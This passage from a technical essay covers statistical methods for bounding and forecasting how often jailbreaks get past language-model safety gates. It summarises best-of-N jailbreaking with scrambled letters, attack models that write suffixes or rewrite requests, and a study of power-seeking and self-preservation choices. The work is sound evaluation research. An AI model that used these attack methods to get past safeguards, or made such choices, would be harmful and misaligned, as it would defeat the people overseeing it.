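\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}L_{\text{low}}^{\,i}(1-L_{\text{low}})^{n-i} = 0.025, \qquad
\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}L_{\text{high}}^{\,i}(1-L_{\text{high}})^{n-i} = 0.025
$$

The lower end of the interval is the leak rate at which k or more leaks would occur in only 2.5% of tests, and the upper end is the rate at which k or fewer would occur in only 2.5%. Ten leaks in 10,000 attempts give an interval from 0.048% to 0.184%, so even ten leaks leave the rate uncertain by a factor of almost four. The interval is exact in the sense that it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time for every n and L. The more familiar interval, two standard errors either side of the estimate, has zero width when k is zero, which is when the evaluator most needs an interval.

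For a safety claim only the upper end matters, so the evaluator can put the whole 5% there. With k = 0 this gives back the rule of three. Each leak then makes the bound worse, or the test longer:

| Leaks found | 95% upper bound after 3,000 attempts | Attempts needed for a bound of 1 in 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.10% | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 0.21% | about 6,300 |
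| 5 | 0.35% | about 10,500 |

These figures assume that the judge labelled every output correctly.

### Many samples from few prompts

Evaluators often sample each prompt several times. Three thousand attempts may consist of 300 prompts with ten answers each, and answers to the same prompt tend to share its fate. Let ρ be the correlation between two answers to one prompt. It is 0 if every prompt has the same elicitation probability, and 1 if every prompt either always leaks or never does. With m answers per prompt, the variance of the observed leak rate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what independent attempts would give, because each answer is correlated with m − 1 others. The test is worth only

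$$
n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}
$$

independent attempts. For 300 prompts, ten answers each and a ρ of 0.5, that is 3,000 / 5.5, or about 545. The rule of three then gives a bound near 0.55% instead of 0.1%.

The formula comes from variances, so it is only approximate for a test with no leaks, but here it is slightly cautious. The leakiest gate that fits a ρ of 0.5 and still passes 5% of the time has a leak rate of 0.50%. In that gate, about one prompt in a hundred leaks half the time and the rest never leak.

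As that example shows, when leaks are rare, ρ is roughly the elicitation probability of the prompt behind a typical leak. It is high if leaks come from a few wordings that often work, and low if they are scattered across many prompts that each rarely work. The evaluator cannot estimate ρ from a test with no leaks, because 3,000 identical refusals contain no variation from which to calculate a correlation. She has to assume a value. She may use the value from an earlier version of the gate that did leak, but the repair may have removed the scattered leaks and left the repeatable ones, which would make ρ higher.

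The cautious choice is ρ = 1, which counts each prompt once and gives a bound of 1%. This bound needs no assumption about ρ. A prompt is at least as likely to leak at least once in ten answers as in one, so a bound on the share of prompts that leak in ten answers is also a bound on L. If new prompts are easy to obtain, using 3,000 different ones is better because it restores the bound of 0.1%, provided they are independent draws from D. Three thousand variations on 30 requests are not independent, because they form 30 clusters of 100.

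### Stopping when the result looks good

The bounds above also assume that the evaluator fixed the length of the test in advance. Suppose the true leak rate is 1 in 1,000 and she wants to publish a bound just below that. She can do so if she sees no leaks in 3,000 attempts, which happens 5% of the time. If she does see a leak, she extends the test to about 4,750 attempts, where a total of one leak still gives a bound below 1 in 1,000. This second chance raises the probability of publishing a false bound to 7.6%. Two more such extensions raise it to about 11%. If she can keep extending the test indefinitely, she is certain to publish a false bound eventually, because the observed rate will at some point fall far enough below the true one by chance.

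Restarting the count after a leak causes a larger error. A developer who patches the gate and restarts after every leak has a 40% chance of at least one clean run in ten tries, even if the patches do nothing. The error comes from what the evaluator does after a leak, not from merely checking the results during a clean run.

A *confidence sequence* repairs this. It is a series of bounds, one after every attempt, which all hold at once with a probability of at least 95%. The evaluator can look as often as she likes and stop for any reason. One way to build it is to bet against each candidate leak rate L. A gambler starts with a stake of 1, and after n attempts with k leaks the stake has become

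$$
K_n(L) = \frac{\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[k=0] + \tfrac12\displaystyle\int_0^1 q^k(1-q)^{n-k}\,dq}{L^k(1-L)^{n-k}}
$$

The stake against a candidate leak rate L is the probability of the observed results under a mixture of rival rates, divided by their probability if L is the true rate. The mixture puts half its weight on a gate that never leaks and spreads the other half evenly over all possible rates. If L is the true rate, the bets are fair and the expected stake stays at 1. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a stake has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching 20. The evaluator can therefore rule out every L for which the stake has reached 20 at any point.

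While nothing has leaked, the bound is about 3.7/n after n attempts, or 0.12% after 3,000. Being able to stop at any time therefore takes about a quarter more attempts than the rule of three to reach the same bound. If attempt 3,001 leaks, the 0.12% bound remains valid because all the bounds hold simultaneously, but improving on it will take many more attempts. A patched gate is a new system, so testing has to restart. The developer has to keep the failed runs in the record and divide the permitted 5% chance of error among all the versions tested.

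### Importance sampling

Running three million attempts and judging every answer is a lot of work to get one number. Some methods reduce this work by using information about the model to focus on the attempts most likely to leak, then correcting for that selection. They produce estimates, which lack the guarantee of the bounds above.

*Importance sampling* draws prompts from a substitute distribution Q that produces leaks more often than D. Suppose that the model gives one fixed answer M(x) to each prompt x, and that s marks leaks with a 1 as before. If D(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of drawing x, then

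$$
L(D) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\,[\,w(x)\,s(M(x))\,], \qquad w(x) = \frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}
$$

The evaluator draws n prompts from Q, multiplies each leak by its weight w(x), and averages over all n. If Q makes a prompt a thousand times more common, a leak on that prompt counts as a thousandth of a leak.

Suppose one prompt in a million from D contains a certain phrase, and the gate leaks on exactly those prompts. The evaluator chooses a Q that includes the phrase half the time. Each leaking prompt then has a weight of 0.000001 / 0.5, or two in a million. About half of 1,000 attempts leak, so the average weight, counting non-leaks as zero, is about one in a million, with a standard error of 3% of that figure. Sampling directly from D would take a billion attempts to reach the same precision.

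Now suppose that a second phrase, just as common under D, also opens the gate, and that Q produces it once in a billion prompts. The true leak rate is then two in a million. In almost every test of 1,000 attempts, the second phrase won't appear and the estimate will be one in a million. If it does appear, its weight is 1,000 and the estimate jumps to about 100%. The method is still unbiased, meaning that the average estimate over endless repetitions is correct, but hardly any single test comes near the true rate.

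Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into these two sources. Writing θ for the true probability and r for the share of attempts under Q that leak,

$$
\frac{\text{Var}(\hat\theta)}{\theta^2} = \frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]
$$

The first term shrinks as Q produces more leaks. The second contains χ², which measures how far Q distorts the proportions among the leaking prompts. χ² is zero with one phrase and above 100 million with two. An evaluator cannot estimate χ² from her results, because the weights she observes all come from the phrase Q favours and look even. Yang and colleagues warn that observed weights cannot certify coverage of unsampled paths.

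Drawing a tenth of the attempts from D itself is a partial safeguard. No weight can then exceed ten, which rules out wild estimates. But if no attempt leaks, the guaranteed bound is only what the rule of three gives for that tenth of the attempts.

### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* needs a score that shows how close a failed attempt came to succeeding. For a refusal, one candidate is the probability that the model gave to starting its answer with "Sure". The method turns one improbable event into a chain of likelier ones. If S is the score and ℓ₁ to ℓ₆ are rising thresholds, with a leak at ℓ₆, then

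$$
\Pr(\text{leak}) = \Pr(S \ge \ell_1) \times \Pr(S \ge \ell_2 \mid S \ge \ell_1) \times \dots \times \Pr(S \ge \ell_6 \mid S \ge \ell_5)
$$

Six stages with a probability of 0.1 each give one in a million. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Draw 1,000 prompts from D, score them, and set ℓ₁ at the score that the best 100 reach.
2. Discard the other 900. Copy the survivors and alter the copies at random until there are 1,000 prompts again, rejecting any alteration that falls below ℓ₁. The rule for altering them has to preserve the proportions that D would give among prompts above ℓ₁.
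3. Score the new set, put ℓ₂ where its best 100 begin, and repeat until a tenth or more of the prompts leak. Multiply the stage probabilities together.

With 900 new prompts at each later stage, this takes 5,500 attempts. The same number of direct attempts would have about a 0.5% chance of producing a leak. If the prompts in each stage were independent, the standard error would be about 23% of the estimate, and direct sampling would need about 18 million attempts to match that precision. In practice, copies resemble the prompts they were made from, so the error is larger. Errors also compound across stages. If the estimate at each of six stages is 20% too high, the final estimate is about three times the true value.

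Like importance sampling, splitting can miss some ways through the gate. If the best 100 prompts in an early stage all belong to one family, the later stages explore only that family. The method also depends on a score that rises gradually. If a nearly correct password produces the same refusal as a random string, with the same token probabilities, the score can't guide the search and splitting is no better than guessing.

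### Extrapolation from hidden states

Both methods have to find leaks before they can estimate how common leaks are. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody knows how to work backwards from a hash, so no search will find an input that produces a chosen one. Anyone can still calculate how probable that hash is by treating the output as random. A well-made password lock would present an evaluator with a similar problem.

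*Activation extrapolation* uses the hidden states that ordinary prompts produce to estimate how often such states would fall in the region that causes the rare output. The simplest version records how far the target token's score is below the highest token score for each prompt. It then fits a bell curve to these shortfalls and uses the curve to estimate the probability that the shortfall reaches zero.

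Wu and Hilton's main version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, collects hidden states from just before the last layer, one for each of n prompts. It picks a direction in which a hidden state would have to move for the model to output the target token, and splits each hidden state into a part a along that direction and a remainder b, so that the two parts are uncorrelated. It then combines each a with every b to make n² synthetic hidden states. The estimate is the share of these that would make the model output the target token. With 65,536 prompts, there are about 4.3 billion combinations, enough in principle to detect an event with a probability of one in a billion.

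The weak point is the recombination, which is valid only if a and b are independent. Uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent. For instance, if both parts tend to be extreme on the same prompts, pairing them at random produces fewer of the combinations that cause the rare output, so the estimate is too low.

### Comparisons on small transformers

Wu and Hilton compared these approaches in cases where they could check the estimates. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Spanish word fragments. Each method estimated how often a model would give one particular token the highest score as the next word. The models always chose the highest-scoring token, so only the prompts were random. Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion prompts of each kind to establish the true frequencies, then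 selected 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method had 65,536 model calls per token, too few for direct sampling to produce most of these events even once.

Two of the methods used importance sampling. One adjusted the frequency of each input token separately, according to how much it raised the target's score. The other took a random walk through whole prompts, replacing one token at a time and favouring replacements that raised the score. Wu and Hilton adapted the walk from a known jailbreak search. They note that almost any red-teaming method can become an estimator this way if its importance weights can be calculated.

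Both forms of importance sampling beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition. The bell-curve method performed worst, barely better than giving the same answer for every token. Of the two forms of importance sampling, adjusting tokens separately worked better on the smallest model, while the random walk worked better on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. The ranking also varied with the kind of prompt.

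The result depends partly on how Wu and Hilton scored the estimates. For a true probability θ and an estimate θ̂, they used the Itakura-Saito loss,

$$
\frac{\theta}{\hat\theta} - \ln\frac{\theta}{\hat\theta} - 1
$$

which depends only on the ratio, so that an error of a factor of ten costs the same at any level of rarity. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7 and one ten times too high costs 1.4. An estimate of zero costs infinitely much, and the methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore passed every method's estimates through a fitted curve before scoring them, choosing the curve with the help of tokens whose true probabilities they knew. An evaluator of a real gate has no such tokens. For her, a false zero is the worst result a method can give, because it looks like a perfect gate.

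In July 2026 Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same benchmark with a new way of scoring and a new estimator. Their loss is

$$
B_\varepsilon(\theta \mid \hat\theta) = \int_{\theta}^{\hat\theta} (t-\theta)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt
$$

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, without adjusting the estimates first. The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalises low estimates relative to high ones. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low receives about the same penalty as one ten times too high, and larger values of α penalise low estimates more. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula is the Itakura-Saito loss. Multiplying each loss by θ^(α−2) before averaging stops the more common events from dominating the average. The loss is also *proper*, meaning an estimator cannot improve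 its expected score by reporting a value above or below its best estimate.

The new estimator applies multilevel splitting to hidden states instead of prompts. A hidden state is a list of numbers, so it can change by tiny amounts, whereas a prompt can only change by whole tokens. Parulekar and Liu rescale the hidden states so that every direction has the same spread, then fit a distribution with heavier tails than a bell curve. The score is the target token's margin over the highest-ranked other token, which is negative until the target ranks first. At each stage, the method discards the hidden states with the lowest scores, copies the rest and moves the copies by random steps biased towards typical hidden states. It rejects any step that would take the score below the current threshold.

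When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, the new method outperformed all the other methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better than the new method because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. The importance-sampling methods, now without the fitted curve, often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens.

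Wu and Hilton's older method tended to overestimate leaks on eight kinds of random prompt in three small models. This seems to favour it for evaluating dangerous behaviour, because evaluators usually care more about underestimates. But the tendency does not provide an upper bound for a different gate, and the method could overestimate one leak and miss another. The new method also had serious misses, especially on hexadecimal strings, where the fitted distribution did not match the tails of the real one. Some of the hidden states it finds may not correspond to any prompt that someone could type. Parulekar and Liu describe its output as diagnostic evidence, not a certificate of safety.

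The reference probabilities that everyone measured against are uncertain for the rarest tokens. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs about four times in 4.3 billion prompts. The Clopper-Pearson interval for four occurrences runs from about 0.25 to 2.4 in a billion, so part of the apparent error on these tokens is noise in the reference.

### From one token to a leaked answer

These experiments are much simpler than the case of a model explaining how to exploit a software flaw. Such an explanation runs to hundreds of tokens and can be worded in countless ways. Realistic prompts are coherent requests rather than strings of independent tokens, and the models behind commercial gates are vastly larger than a four-layer transformer. A leak also cannot be defined exactly by token scores, so a judge has to recognise it. Wu and Hilton concede that a harmful output consisting of one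 known token would be easy to filter out.

For whole answers, researchers usually fix the prompt and estimate its elicitation probability p(x), where the randomness comes from sampling the answer. The importance weight is then a product over the answer's tokens, so small differences between Q and the real model compound. If every token of a leaking answer is 5% less likely under Q than under the real model, a 200-token answer has a weight of about 28,500.

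In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make harmful answers more common while keeping the importance weights from becoming extreme. Their Q is the same model with a vector added to its hidden states to make it less likely to refuse. They blend its token probabilities with those of the unaltered model, and after the first few tokens they can switch to the unaltered model entirely. From then on, the two distributions agree, so the weight stops changing. This suits refusals because an answer that has begun to comply will often continue.

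They tested five models on 313 plainly worded harmful requests. When Phi-4 gave its single most likely answer, 1.0% of the requests produced harmful output. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 27.1% of the requests produced harmful output at least once. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 1.6% to 74.0%. Importance sampling matched the estimates from direct sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to the leaks an evaluator cares about, but the two methods agreed on requests where harmful output was likely enough for direct sampling to detect as well.

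Estimates below about one in 10,000 cannot be checked against an observed rate. Angell and colleagues report a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 on one request, and confirming it would take trillions of answers. That probability also applies to only one wording of the request, and they found a paraphrase with a probability of 0.15%, some 300 million times higher.

Yang and colleagues studied rarer events, choosing ones whose probabilities they could establish independently, such as the appearance of certain tokens in an answer. They trained a copy of the model to produce the event more often while penalising it for drifting from the original. For events rarer than one in ten million, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included, in the setting where results were easiest to check. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, a small model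 from 2019, 95% of estimates for such events were within about a factor of 16 of the true probability. That is a good result for a one-in-a-billion event, but a single published figure could still be far off, and these events are much simpler than a harmful explanation.

A different approach alters whole answers without training a substitute model. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) cut a finished answer at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result according to a score. They used this method to study how often a small model trained on children's stories writes something hard to read. Yang and colleagues tried it on events rarer than about one in 100,000 and found none. Small edits to a refusal mostly produce other refusals.

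Splitting can also work on partial answers. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause generation at intervals, group the partial answers by how promising they look, and give each group an equal number of continuations. The continuations in a group share its probability, so the estimate is unbiased however the answers are grouped. For a toxic story with a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000, the best grouping, which relied on hidden states in the early stages, was 2.2 times as efficient as direct sampling. Grouping only by a toxicity score was less efficient than direct sampling, because the opening words of a story rarely show whether it will become toxic. Even with the best grouping, the estimates from 40 runs had a standard deviation larger than the probability itself.

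Nearly all of these methods need the model's weights or hidden states, which are available to a developer but not to an outside evaluator of Fable 5. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) shows that splitting can work with only prompts and responses. The researchers generated random 40-token prompts with the help of a small open model and estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would respond with at least 20,000 tokens. For Sonnet at a high reasoning setting, they used four stages and 3,700 queries to estimate a probability of 3.4 in 10,000. On four combinations of open model and behaviour where they could also sample directly, the average splitting estimates agreed with the direct ones. They do not claim that the method is accurate for probabilities below the range of those checks.

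Their estimates also depended heavily on D. Using a different small model to generate the prompts changed some probabilities by a factor of up to 100. Length is also unusually convenient to estimate this way, because a response of 2,000 tokens is closer to 20,000 than one of 500. If a gate returns the same block message to every failed attempt, the attempts all get the same score. Eshra and colleagues note that such ties can bias the estimate at each stage, and that their method does not yet correct for them.

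## Extrapolating from a small test to many attempts

An attacker may make thousands of attempts for every one that an evaluator can test. Simulating a deployment does not solve this problem. Eshra and colleagues note that OpenAI's simulations, which estimate how common a behaviour will be in use, lose resolution when the behaviour is rare. The evaluator therefore has to extrapolate, and the average leak rate per attempt is not enough to do so.

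### One coin or many

Suppose an attacker wants an answer to one request and sends it N times, perhaps with random spelling changes. Let p be the chance that one attempt leaks. If p were the same for every request and attempts were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − (1 − p)^N. In practice, some requests leak easily and others hardly ever. The easy ones leak within a few attempts, so the requests that have not yet leaked are increasingly the hard ones, and further attempts produce fewer new leaks.

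The *Beta distribution* is a convenient model of this variation. It spreads p over the range from 0 to 1 with density

$$
\frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}
$$

where B(α, β), the Beta function, is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The average of p is α/(α + β), and a smaller α puts more of the requests very close to zero. To find the chance that all N attempts on a randomly chosen request fail, average (1 − p)^N over this density:

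$$
\int_0^1 (1-p)^N\,\frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\,dp = \frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}
$$

The integral is easy because (1 − p)^N only adds N to an exponent that is already there. The probability of at least one leak is therefore

$$
F(N) = 1 - \frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}
$$

By the same step, if the first N attempts at a request all fail, its p follows a Beta distribution with parameters α and β + N, so the next attempt succeeds with probability α/(α + β + N). For α = 0.5 and β = 50, this probability is about 1% at the start, 0.33% after 100 failures and 0.05% after 1,000. The table compares this case with one where p equals the average for every request.

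| Attempts | Leak probability, unequal requests | Leak probability, equal requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 8.8% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 42% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 78% | 99.995% |
| 10,000 | 93% | practically 100% |

When N is large, the share of requests still unbroken follows a power law:

$$
1 - F(N) \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}
$$

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. In the example, the unbroken share is about 7.05/√N, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many attempts. Reaching a 99% chance of a leak takes about half a million attempts, compared with about 460 if all requests were equally likely to leak. The difference would have the same direction if p varied according to a distribution other than the Beta. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), a study of repeated attempts at reasoning problems, notes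 that putting the average p into the coin formula can overstate the chance of success whenever p varies.

The lower figures apply only to an attacker who needs one particular answer. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, also consider attempts that each target a new request chosen at random. Such attempts do behave like tosses of one coin, so an attacker who is satisfied with any withheld answer has a 63% chance of success after 100 attempts, not 42%. An evaluator has to decide which attacker her forecast describes.

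### The best-of-N power law

Researchers found the power law in data before they had the model that explains it. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested an attack that randomly scrambles letters, changes capitals and alters characters in a request, and sends new variations until one works. They tried it on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the plain requests on one attempt, and with 78% when given up to 10,000 random variations of each. People reviewed the outputs that the automated judge had flagged.

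For most models the results fitted the curve

$$
-\ln F(N) = a\,N^{-b}
$$

with constants a and b that depended on the model and on whether the request came as text, image or sound. When F is close to 1, −ln F is almost equal to 1 − F, and the curve matches the tail of the Beta model with b = α. Hughes and colleagues fitted it to the first 1,000 text attempts and forecast the result after 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Including images and sound, where they forecast to 7,200 attempts, the average was 4.6. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that leaked most.

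The power law was puzzling at first, because the chance that any single request keeps failing falls exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed the exponential fall for individual requests and showed that the average falls more slowly because a few requests with a tiny p keep failing long after the others have succeeded. They proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of p near zero behaves like p^(b−1), as it does in a Beta distribution with α = b. Llama 3 8B was the exception in the 2024 data, with an average failure rate that fell faster than any power law. Every request to that model had succeeded within the test budget, so it lacked the very hard requests that slow the decline.

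### SABER

Feng and colleagues built a forecasting method on the Beta model and called it SABER. It has three steps.

1. Send each of K requests n times and count the leaks, k₁ to k_K.
2. Find the α and β that make these counts most probable, by maximising

$$
\prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{B(k_i+\alpha,\; n-k_i+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}
$$

3. Start from the share of requests that leaked within n attempts and use only the fitted exponent to extrapolate:

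$$
\hat F(N) = 1 - \big(1 - F(n)\big)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\hat\alpha}
$$

The last step, *anchoring*, bases the forecast on something the evaluator measured and removes β from the formula. This limits the error if the true distribution is not quite a Beta. In the running example, where 42% of requests leak within 100 attempts, the anchored forecast for 1,000 attempts is 82%, but the correct figure is 78%. The forecast is too high because 100 attempts is not much larger than β, so the power law is not yet accurate. Feng and colleagues' correction for such cases adds β + (α − 1)/2 to both n and N, which lowers the forecast here to 78%.

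They tested SABER on the same 159 requests with two models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini), three attacks and two automated judges, which made 12 combinations. The first attack randomly alters letters. The second, ADV-LLM, is a model trained to write suffixes that make other models comply. The third, Jailbreak-R1, is a reasoning model that rewrites requests. For each combination, they collected 10,000 attempts per request, fitted SABER to 100 of them and predicted the share of requests that would leak within 1,000 attempts.

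SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline that uses each request's observed leak frequency as its p. The baseline is less accurate because it sets p to zero for any request that didn't leak in 100 attempts, although a request with a p of 0.001 has a 90% chance of producing no leaks in that many attempts.

SABER's largest error was on altered letters against GPT-4.1-mini, where it predicted 82.5% with one judge and the true figure was 88.6%. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than forecasting too high. The Beta distribution fitted the data acceptably in only nine of the 12 combinations, though the forecasts for the other three were fairly close.

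The exponent can matter more than the first-attempt success rate. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted average p with one judge was 27% for ADV-LLM and 15% for altered letters, but the exponents were 0.16 and 0.37 respectively. Altered letters had overtaken ADV-LLM by the fifteenth attempt. A developer who ranks attacks by first-attempt success could therefore defend against the wrong one.

In all 12 combinations, at least 72% of requests were broken within 1,000 attempts. But a strong gate may produce no leaks in the test. The fitted α then shrinks towards zero, and SABER forecasts no leaks at any budget. The evaluator still has the confidence bounds for a fixed sample, but she cannot use SABER to estimate how the risk grows with more attempts.

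How she divides her attempts between requests also affects the forecast. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues with 10,000 attempts in total, the uncertainty in α was smallest with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) had already fitted the same Beta model to repeated attempts. It recommends concentrating attempts on the requests that have leaked least. The curve at large N depends almost entirely on these requests, and whether an easy request has a p of 25% or 75% makes little difference.

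### When the exponent changes

A straight line fitted to a short test may have the wrong slope for a long attack. In an example from Kazdan and colleagues, the unbroken share is the sum of two power laws, one large and falling quickly, the other small and falling slowly. A short test measures the first, but the second determines the result at large N, so a forecast from the short test would overstate the leakage.

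The error can also go the other way. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that best-of-N attacks do not follow a fixed power law. In its model, borrowed from the physics of glassy materials, the logarithm of p roughly follows a bell curve across requests. This leaves fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution does, so the exponent keeps growing with N. In an experiment with 400 requests, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after hundreds of attempts, with no sign of levelling off. A forecast that fixed the exponent at an early value would be too low, which might also explain some of SABER's underestimates.

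Biroli fitted his model to at most 100 random variations per request on two Qwen models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and extrapolated to 10,000. His forecasts of the share of requests left unbroken were typically off by a factor of 1.2, compared with 1.7 on the smaller model and 2 on the larger for Feng and colleagues' Beta model. His model also predicted results for requests left out of the fit. This is good evidence against a constant exponent, but it comes from small open models, and most of the experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which a chat user cannot do.

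The length of the request list can also distort the curve. Once nearly every request has leaked, the measured curve depends on the hardest one and falls exponentially, as it would for any single request. Other researchers had reported a switch to exponential growth at large N, which Biroli attributes to this effect. A test in which all 400 requests eventually leak therefore gives no information about requests harder than the hardest on the list.

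Some requests may never leak. Feng and colleagues show how to add a share π of unbreakable requests to the Beta model, so that F(N) levels off at 1 − π instead of approaching 1. However, π is hard to estimate, because 100 attempts are too few to distinguish an unbreakable request from one with a p of one in 100,000, which a million attempts would almost certainly break.

The forecast also includes the judge's errors. On the same outputs, one of Biroli's judges flagged 4.4% as unsafe and the other flagged 0.3%. When people audited a sample, they agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. His model extrapolated well with either judge, so it can accurately forecast a quantity that is mostly false alarms.

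### Forecasting the most dangerous prompt

Jones and colleagues developed a method that can work before anything has leaked. It uses the elicitation probabilities of individual prompts, which an evaluator can measure even when the model's sampled answers are all harmless. They measured them in three ways:

- They calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence from the model's token probabilities. This needs no sampling, but it misses every other wording of the same information.
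- They calculated the probability of the most informative word in that sentence, given the words before it. This is just as cheap and gives larger values, but it assumes an attacker who can write the beginning of the model's answer.
- They sampled 100 or more answers to each prompt and counted those that contained the informative word. This is closest to a real leak and by far the most expensive.

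The method then converts each elicitation probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. *Extreme value theory* describes the largest of many independent draws. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest draw approaches one of three families as the number of draws grows. If it approaches the one called the Gumbel family, the chance of a score above ψ falls exponentially at the high end:

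$$
\ln \Pr(\text{score} > \psi) \approx b - c\,\psi
$$

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Setting the chance to 1/n and converting the score back to a probability gives

$$
-\ln Q(n) \approx e^{-b/c}\,n^{-1/c}
$$

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore divides −ln Q by the same factor. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in nine million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 3,000. −ln Q has then halved from 16 to 8. If it continues to halve, one prompt in 10,000 will have a probability above 1.8%, and one in 100,000 will have a probability above 13.5%. A test that sampled one answer to each of 1,000 prompts would probably find no leak, even though the trend towards one was measurable.

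Jones and colleagues estimate b and c by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. They assume that the scores belong to the Gumbel family, which the theorem does not guarantee. They chose this family by analogy with the scaling laws of model training, treating each extra prompt as a further step of optimisation, and then checked the forecasts against larger samples.

The misuse experiments covered ten dangerous chemicals and nine questions about biological agents. A model without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts for each, and any prompt that already contained the answer was removed. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. A second set of experiments tested whether different system prompts led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking, self-preservation or copying itself elsewhere on two-option questions. Most forecasts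 used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to predict the outcome for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

They compared the method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten and an error of 2 means a factor of a hundred.

| Behaviour | Quantity forecast | Gumbel method | Log-normal baseline |
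| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful information | Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful information | Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Harmful information | Chance of at least one leak | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices | Highest elicitation probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices | Share of prompts above a threshold | 1.0 | 4.1 |

Jones and colleagues forecast the chance of at least one leak across up to 500,000 prompts, which they simulated by drawing repeatedly from their 100,000 prompts.

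An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, but 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The method is usually informative but occasionally useless, and an evaluator can't tell from the test which forecasts are useless. Most of the large errors were in forecasts of tiny probabilities of one exact sentence, and the average errors in the probabilities themselves were below 0.02. The Gumbel method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

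The experiment with sampled answers is the most relevant to a gate, because it counted any answer with the key information. It used Claude 3.5 Haiku and made forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts. The average error in the highest elicitation probability was 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of 1.5. When no test prompt reached 50% but a later one did, the forecast was above 50% three times out of four. Measuring a small p this way takes many answers per prompt, but with the importance sampling of Angell and colleagues, 500 can be enough when p is about one in 10,000.

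### Prompts from outside the test

These forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. α and β are specific to a particular list of requests, attack and judge, and Jones and colleagues varied the number of prompts but not their kind. They suggest building the test set from past usage or a small trial release. This is reasonable for ordinary users, whose requests change slowly, but much less so for a gate, because people who want to get through it have a reason to write prompts that past users did not.

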